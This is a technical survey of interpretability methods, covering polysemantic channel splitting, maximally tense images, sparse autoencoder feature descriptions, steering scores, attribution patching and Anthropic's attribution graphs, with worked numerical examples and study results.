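When a channel responds to several features, the optimiser may show only one of them and leave out the one that mattered. Starting from different noise doesn't always help. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a hidden unit whose synthesised image was the same mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub wherever the optimisation started.

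To detect polysemantic channels, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues examine the channels one layer below. With channel 1660 as the target, they average each lower channel's gradient × activation separately over photographs of clocks and of cauliflowers. If channel 1660 responded to one thing that both classes share, the two lists of averages should be similar. Their cosine similarity was only 0.47, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction.

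They then split the channel. Suppose its activation is 2p + 2q + r, where p responds to clock parts, q to cauliflower and r to both. One new channel computes 2p + r and another computes 2q + r. A third computes r, which the network subtracts to avoid counting it twice, leaving the total unchanged. Across all the polysemantic channels they found in that layer, the first new channel had 114% of the original activation on photographs of its own class and −9% on the other class. The second had 125% and −21%. The new pictures for channel 1660 were clearer, though the clock one still showed faint traces of cauliflower.

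This method needs class labels and separates only two classes at a time. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) remove both limits in *DUNE*. For the images that activate a unit most, they calculate how much each lower-layer unit contributed to the activation, then group images with similar contributions. Each group gets its own subunit, and the subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the network's output doesn't change. Sparse autoencoders also separate features but reproduce the activations only approximately.

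The subunits add up to the original unit, so its gradient × activation score can be divided among them. If an activation of 6 splits into 5.5 for dogs, 0.3 for violins and 0.2 for oceans, and the gradient is 0.5, the dog subunit gets 2.75 of the total score of 3. A reader can then look at the dog subunit's picture alone.

Some evidence suggests that separated features are both clearer and more important than single neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) compares 80 neurons in ResNet-50 with directions that a matrix factorisation found in the activations for each neuron's top 300 images. Across three experiments, which recruited 560 people in total, participants were better at matching new images to a direction's examples than to a neuron's, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. Removing a direction also lowered the logit more, on average, than removing a neuron. The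 matching task measures whether a set of images looks coherent, which the paper calls a loose proxy for understanding.

### What suppresses a channel

Channels that lower the output are easy to misread. If a list of important channels doesn't show the sign of each score, a reader may think the delivery van's grass channel supported the label, when it actually lowered the label's score.

What suppresses the channel itself is harder to show, because maximisation finds only what excites it. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) ask how a banana detector avoids firing on a duck's bill. The network may use negative weights to cancel the activation that the resemblance would cause.

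Minimising the activation, an obvious alternative, has two reported problems. A ReLU turns every negative total into zero, so a total of −20 has the same effect on later layers as a total of −1. The least activating images are also hard to relate to the most activating ones. In an experiment with GoogLeNet, people could learn to predict the former from the latter in the first layer, but not in later ones.

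Hamblin and colleagues instead look for maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit the channel at the same time. They calculate the gradient × activation of every channel in the layer below, with the chosen channel as the target, and add up the positive and negative scores separately. With three lower channels, the results might be:

| Image | Scores | Positive total | Negative total | Channel's activation |
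|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +6, +3, 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Duck's bill | +5, +2, −8 | 7 | −8 | 0 |
| Blank wall | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The channel is inactive for both the bill and the wall, but only the bill shows what the negative weight is for, because without that weight the bill would give the channel an activation of 7. The calculation works only if the scores add up to roughly the channel's activation. Hamblin and colleagues checked this for logits and found that the totals closely matched the logits, except when they traced the scores back to the pixels or to very early layers.

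The researchers applied the method to a well-studied curve detector in GoogLeNet. In some tense images, one curve excited the channel and another curve elsewhere inhibited it. In others, both effects came from the same spot, so a heatmap couldn't separate them. For these images, the researchers synthesised one image from the positive scores and another from the negative ones.

Hesse and colleagues, in their study of absent concepts, are more optimistic about minimisation. They took the 100 photographs that most activated each channel in a network's last convolutional layer and pasted a small patch into a corner of each photograph. In VGG-19, a random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while a patch from the images that activate the channel least lowered it to 0.94. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. The least activating images therefore contain something that suppresses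 the channel, even in late layers.

I think the two results are compatible. A photograph that excites the channel but has an inhibiting patch pasted into it is much like a tense image. People may be unable to guess from a channel's top photographs what suppresses it, but they can still learn something from seeing what does. Hesse and colleagues also found channels that responded to one dog breed and were suppressed by features of a similar one, as with the Border Collie and the Leonberger.

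Tense images are less reliable in deep layers. A network may represent more features than it has channels, which makes the features overlap, and it may use negative weights just to cancel the overlap. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers, a task that takes 12 hidden units to do exactly. With fewer units, inputs excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. In GoogLeNet's deeper layers, different channels often had the same tense images, which suggests that many of these images reflect overlap and give little information about the individual channel.

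### Tests of newer pictures

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues that matches the activations of real images instead of maximising one unit, deals directly with the problem of unnatural pictures. They tested it partly by synthesising images for ImageNet classes and checking whether networks recognised them. For ResNet-50, the results were:

| Images | Recognised by ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
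|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion, which also matches feature statistics | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO, the 2023 method that changes only the phase | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| The 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% |

CLIP recognised 69.1% of real photographs in the same test. ResNet-50 assigned most of the MACO and 2017 images to the wrong class, although they were made to raise the correct class's logit in that network. This is further evidence that maximisation can produce images that a network doesn't treat like real examples.

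Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well class images matched a word, rate how well a hidden unit's image matched its top examples, and describe images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. For hidden units, though, VITAL makes its image resemble the features of highly activating photographs, so a good match with them is partly built in. Any errors in the relevance scores would also carry over into the image. The images still look more like paintings than photographs, and complex spatial arrangements remain difficult.

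Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, come closer to testing both steps together, scoring features and then showing them. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers and, for each of 559 photographs, selected the three features with the highest gradient × input. For each feature, participants saw a synthesised image, nine top examples and heatmaps. They then either clicked where they thought the feature would fire in a new photograph or described the feature in words.

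A click at a point with average heatmap strength scored 50, and a click at the strongest point scored 100. The median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features but agreed least about what those features were. Six networks are too few to measure the relationship precisely, but people's confidence that they understand a picture seems to be weak evidence that they do.

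The study also casts doubt on an older test, in which people see a unit's most and least activating images and choose which of two new images activates it more. Colin and colleagues replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which should have given almost no information. People still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the least activating ones. An earlier study had rated ResNet-50's units as easier to interpret, with a score of 83% against 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the scores from the middle-ranked images leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which reverses the order.

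### Four combinations of score and picture

An accurate picture here is one that correctly shows what excites the channel, even if it leaves out what suppresses it.

| Is the channel important for this output? | Is its picture accurate? | Wrong conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Everything in the picture is in the photograph and supported the label, although the channel may be polysemantic or may have lowered the score. |
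| Yes | No | The network relied on what the picture shows, such as a donut when the channel responded to a feather. |
| No | Yes | The network relied on the feature because a channel clearly detected it, such as the text on a car. |
| No | No | The network ignored what the picture shows, although another channel may have detected it and affected the output. |

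## Does the same distinction hold in language models?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it also ends in logits, one for each token that could come next. A unit in an earlier layer may respond to text about business, but that doesn't show how much the unit raised the logit of a particular next token. The distinction is in some ways easier to study here than in GoogLeNet, because people can read the tokens whose logits a unit changes as easily as the texts that make it fire.

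### From channels to features

The closest counterpart of a channel in a language model is an MLP neuron, which applies the same detector at every token. But single neurons are often polysemantic, so researchers now mostly study the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

An SAE takes the activations x at one point in the model, usually the running representation that each block passes to the next, and computes

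a = σ(W·x + b)

x̂ = D·a + c

The function σ replaces low values with zero. Each entry of a is one feature's activation, and x̂ is a reconstruction of x. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most features at zero for any given token. GPT-2 Small has 768 activations at such a point, and one SAE for it has 32,768 features.

A feature's encoder weights, a row of W, determine which inputs make it fire. Its decoder vector, a column of D, is what it adds to the reconstruction when it fires, and is the only part of the feature that later layers receive. These autoencoders learn from activations alone, unlike those that Melander and colleagues trained on contributions, so nothing in their training requires a feature to affect the output.

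The counterpart of a channel's picture is a feature's top-activating texts, the passages from a large collection on which the feature is most active, with the tokens where it fired highlighted. Another language model usually reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "references to political events and milestones". Like a channel's picture, this description depends only on the layers up to the feature.

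### What a feature responds to and what it promotes

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares these descriptions with ones made from the tokens that a feature promotes, which it finds in two ways. One method multiplies the feature's decoder vector by the matrix that turns the last layer's output into logits. If the vector is (1, 2), a token with weights (0.5, 1) gets 2.5 and a token with weights (1, −0.5) gets 0, so the feature promotes the first token. This takes a single multiplication, but it ignores the effect of the layers between the feature and the logits. The other method runs the model on 32 random prompts, holds the feature at a high value, and records which logits change most.

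One feature fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and the tokens it promotes concern war. Neither fact alone describes the feature well, but together they suggest that it promotes the word "war" in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

They tested each description in two ways, on neurons and SAE features from four models. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they turned the feature up while its model wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text matched the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

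Descriptions from activating texts did better on the input test, and descriptions from promoted tokens did better on the output test, by margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests. On Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, the combinations were 6% to 10% ahead of the best single method. The one exception was a procedure that writes several descriptions from activating texts and keeps the one that best predicts activations. It stayed slightly ahead on the input test.

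Even the good descriptions predicted effects only moderately well. The judge chose correctly about 66% of the time for features in the running representation and 45% to 50% for those in MLP layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call the output test fairly noisy.

They then read the two descriptions side by side for 100 features of Gemma-2 2B, using only cases where the descriptions had passed the tests:

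| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Much the same | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Promoted tokens give a broader version of the concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

For one feature in the last group, the texts mentioned notable places and organisations, while the promoted tokens were about self-reflection and purpose. The selection probably makes the agreement look better than it would be for features in general.

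Descriptions from promoted tokens also work when no text in the collection activates a feature. In some of the SAEs, up to 29% of the features never fired on the collection, and researchers usually call these dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of them and built prompts from the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the running representation and 9% of those in MLP layers. The method can't describe a feature whose effect is hard to put into words, such as one that tracks position in the text.

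A list of promoted tokens shows what tends to happen when someone turns a feature up. Unlike an attribution score, it doesn't show how much the feature contributed to a particular output. If the model writes "war" in an article about tariffs, a feature that promotes "war" may have been inactive, or another feature may have contributed most to that word.

### Input features and output features

Steering means turning a feature up to change what the model writes. It fails if the feature has little effect, even when its description is clear. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) introduces two scores to separate features that mainly reflect the input from those that mainly affect the output. Both scores start with the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes most.

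For the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and take the token in each where the feature is most active. The score is the share of these that are also among the 20 promoted tokens.

For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and turn the feature up to a high value. They then find the promoted token that now ranks highest among the possible next tokens, and compute

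(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, this quantity is 0.018 for a token ranked 100th with a probability of 0.02, and about 0.8 for a token ranked first with a probability of 0.8. The score is this quantity minus its value without the intervention.

Two features of Gemma-2 show the contrast:

| Feature | Input score | Output score | When the researchers turned it up |
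|---|---|---|---|
| "Primary", layer 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | No useful effect, then "school" over and over |
| "Hair", layer 22 | 0 | 0.81 | A fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair |

The "primary" feature fires on the word "primary". When the feature is set to a high value, the model behaves as if that word had just appeared, and "school" is a natural continuation. The feature's effect therefore depends on what later layers do with the information that "primary" is present.

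An input score of zero means that the tokens on which the feature fires are not the ones it promotes. The activating texts can still have an obvious theme, as they do for the business feature that promotes war, which would probably score near zero. A feature with a low output score can still be important, because it can affect the answer through other features without promoting any token directly.

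Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in each layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, so choosing features by their activating texts will often select ones that are poor for steering.

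To test this, they steered the models with many features and counted how often the generated text contained the promoted tokens. Keeping only features with high output scores increased the average count two to three times, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing randomly chosen features made no significant difference. The filter also helped when they used only late-layer features, so it does more than pick out late layers. But the output score and the count rely on the same list of tokens, so some of the improvement is unsurprising.

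AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gives a more independent test. A judge model rates whether the text is fluent, follows the instruction and includes the intended concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. The results for the larger model were:

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as the benchmark first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features without the filter, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
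| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered features score about three times as high as the benchmark's original figures. Only part of this gain comes from the filter, since the unfiltered features in the new experiment already scored higher than those figures. The filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

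Better descriptions may also close some of the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with tags that people had given to online forum posts, such as "baseball". A feature got a tag if it fired often on posts with that tag and rarely on others. When they also filtered features by output score, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting. Even without this filter, many features brought their labelled topic into the text. So an input description can be a good guide to a feature's effect, at least for broad topics and carefully matched labels.

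### The effect changes with the context

Output scores come from one neutral prompt, but a feature may do different things in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using a method called feature-effect geometry analysis. They remove one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active, record how every logit changes each time, and examine the shape of the cloud these changes form.

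The simplest shape is a single direction, where removing the feature always moves the logits the same way. To detect it, the method averages the cosine similarity between every pair of logit changes. A feature whose removal always lowered only the "France" logit would score 1. A feature might instead help the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing it could lower the logit of "apple" by 2 in one prompt and the logit of "car" by 2 in another. Considering only those two logits, the changes are (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and their cosine similarity is 0. The feature does the same job in both prompts, but its importance to "apple" is 2 in the first and 0 in the second.

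Hoang and colleagues call such features pointer-like. They selected them from four tasks: copying, looking up labels, applying rules with made-up words, and translation. This gave 239 cases across three kinds of SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Only three had a single direction, and three more fitted into a few dimensions. The effects were diffuse in 74, and the other 159 fitted none of the method's categories, so they don't count as evidence either way.

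They also studied value-like features, which carry a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. Only 25 of the roughly 10,600 features with enough data had one stable effect, although value-like features might seem more likely to have one. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some low-dimensional structure, usually with several directions.

The pointer-like features were still important. Removing a set of nine together lowered accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. A feature can therefore be essential to a task without having one importance score that holds across prompts. The wheel channel in the van example depended on context in the same way. The experiments cover one model and one layer, with highly structured prompts, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

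*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) found related problems in four models. Steering with one feature could push the output in inconsistent directions and disturb unrelated features in later layers. Some of these effects could be predicted before steering, for example from how many other decoder vectors lie close to the feature's own. The best predictor differed between models, so there is no general rule for identifying features that avoid these problems.

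### Convincing features that do little

Some failures come from the description itself. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compares its method for writing feature descriptions with published descriptions, and gives two examples of published ones that sound plausible but are wrong. One feature was described as responding to web development instructions, and another to third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit these descriptions didn't activate the features. The first responds to code in the programming language Dart, and the second to the word "Hates" in film titles.

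A feature can also look right but never fire. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network whose true features he knew. Researchers often count a true feature as found if some decoder vector points almost along the same line. By that standard, a well-trained SAE found all 22 features, but two of the matches had no effect when he removed them. In a badly degraded SAE, 17 of 22 matches had no effect.

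One cause is that the network stores two features as opposite directions on one line, v and −v. A decoder vector along v matches both if the comparison ignores sign. The SAE feature fires only when v is present, so it stays at zero when −v is present, and removing it then changes nothing. But subtracting its decoder vector can still produce the effect of −v, so the feature is good for steering even though it is useless for monitoring. Bal also checked 83 concepts in GPT-2 Small. Only seven had a close match, and one of those had no effect, so there are too few cases to estimate how common the problem is.

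A feature's importance score also depends on the SAE it comes from. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines the simplest features, those that respond to a single token. Removing such a feature lowered its token's logit in six models and three families of SAE. But the feature for a given token could be necessary in one family and redundant in another, even on the same model.

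Measuring the effect of removal requires some care, because an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends adding only the change to the original activations:

x′ = x + D·(a′ − a)

where a′ is the edited list of feature activations. Suppose an activation is 10, its reconstruction is 9, and the feature contributes 2. Using the edited reconstruction gives 7, which mixes the removal with the SAE's error of 1. The formula gives 8. The survey also separates the evidence for two claims. To support a description, researchers should test it on similar cases where the feature ought not to fire. To support a claim about effects, they need an intervention that produces the predicted change.

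Agreement between scoring methods cannot replace such an intervention. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored the SAE features of GPT-2 Small on film reviews using integrated gradients, gradient × activation and SHAP. The methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the effect of steering at only 0.20 to 0.28, and hardly at all with its direction.

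This is weaker evidence against the scores than it looks. The scores explained the output of a small classifier, or probe, that Xie and Al-Moubayed had trained on the features, but the steering effects were changes in the model's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". A feature may affect the probe's output and not the model's, so part of the mismatch comes from this difference in targets. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies this difference by comparing the features that a probe relies on with those that drive the model's behaviour.

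In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew which features should matter. When they added a phrase with clear sentiment, the scores identified the affected features fairly well, at 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the word carrying the sentiment, the result was 0.52. Scores computed on the edited sentence can't easily reflect the importance of something that is no longer there, just as a map of an Irish setter can't show the missing spaniel features.

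### Attribution patching

Researchers often look for the components that matter for an output by comparing two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They might measure the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". In activation patching, they run the model on the first prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from the second, and measure how much this difference changes. This measures the effect of the replacement directly, but it needs a separate run for each component, and *AtP* (2024) notes that a large model may have billions of them.

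Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = g·(a′ − a)

Here a and a′ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and g is the gradient of the target at a. This is gradient × activation with the change between prompts in place of the activation, so the second prompt serves as the baseline.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant between a and a′. Suppose the target is 4a − a², and the replacement changes a from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 8, but the target rises by only 4. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found errors of this size in practice when comparing estimated and measured effects for the connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were on average about twice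 as large. The title's claim is about finding known sets of important connections, which depends more on ranking the connections well than on estimating the sizes of their effects accurately.

Saturation can also make the estimate too small. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which borrows from integrated gradients, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it to score all of a model's components at once.

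Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the error. They found that it comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds, not from the curve of the patched component's own activation function. The two kinds of curvature differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated, so corrections based on the component alone fail. They add a second term to the estimate:

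g·(a′ − a) + ½·H·(a′ − a)²

For a single activation, H is the rate at which the gradient changes. In the example above, H is −2, the second term is −4, and the corrected estimate is 4, which is right. Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a reliability score, here 0.5. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

One suggested method scores every component with little compute, flags the unreliable scores, and corrects only those. Splitting the step from a to a′ into five parts and correcting each reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task at that scale.

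Better estimates still only rank components and don't show what any of them responds to. Attribution graphs add that step.

### Attribution graphs, step by step

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Their main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG".

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Its features take their input at one layer and can add to the output of every later MLP layer. The largest one for this model has 10 million features.
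2. Run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. Add back the transcoder's errors as fixed terms, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The new network then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. Draw an edge between each pair of active features, and from the features to the logit. An edge's strength is the earlier feature's activation times the weight that connects it to the later one. Because the researchers have frozen everything else, these direct effects are linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its total input.
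4. Compute each feature's influence on the logit through all paths, and discard the features and edges with little influence. This usually removes about 90% of the features but only about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Label the remaining features from their top-activating texts, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to. Group those that play the same role.
6. Suppress a group in the original model, and check whether the later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

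Step 4 calculates influence from each feature's share of the input. If feature P supplies 60% of the logit's input and Q supplies 40%, and feature R supplies half of Q's input and none of P's, then R's influence is 50% of 40%, or 20%. The calculation uses absolute values, so a feature that lowers the logit can have as much influence as one that raises it. A reader has to look at the edges to see the sign.

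The graph for "DAG" contains groups for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter, and those lead to features that promote "DAG". Three separate features fire on "Digital", in different cases and contexts. Their top-activating texts would suggest that their role concerns digital things, but here they matter only because the word begins with D. Ameisen and colleagues could see this only from the connections to later features. In another graph, a feature that helps with "Michael Jordan" fires more strongly on "synergy", so its top text would mislead a reader about its role in that prompt.

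To check the scores, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. Influence predicted the effect on the output best, followed by the direct edge to the logit. The feature's activation came last, as it had for the channels of GoogLeNet. For pairs of features, the influence of one on the other had a correlation of 0.72 with how much the second changed when they removed the first.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method. The PyPI page for the library, circuit-tracer, lists attribution, visualisation and intervention as separate functions. Researchers have since used it on open models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the final logit. Labelling the features takes the most human work, and *Automated Attribution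 Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate it by grouping them after the graph is finished, without changing the scores.

### Where attribution graphs fail

Because step 2 freezes the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that fires on the tokens after the correct option. It doesn't show the interesting part, which is how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

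The transcoder's errors appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. They usually account for a modest share of the influence, but sometimes for most of it. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers questions about a well-known person partly because the features for declining stay off. Comparing a famous name with an invented one, "Michael Batkin", revealed this.

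Features may also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each feature that promotes "during" was active on only some of the prompts, so a label like "say 'during'" is too general for any of them.

Intervention tests also have weaknesses. Changing the answer often required pushing features to negative values, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. With attention frozen, a direct connection between two features is almost certain to pass the test, so only the indirect effects are informative. When the original model and its replacement were given the same disturbance, their reactions were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

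Errors in the labels are the hardest to notice. Ameisen and colleagues found some of them when studying addition, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature fired. From ordinary top-activating texts, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, and the feature's score is the same under either. Under the wrong label, the feature should also fire for 37 + 58, which also ends in 5, but it doesn't.
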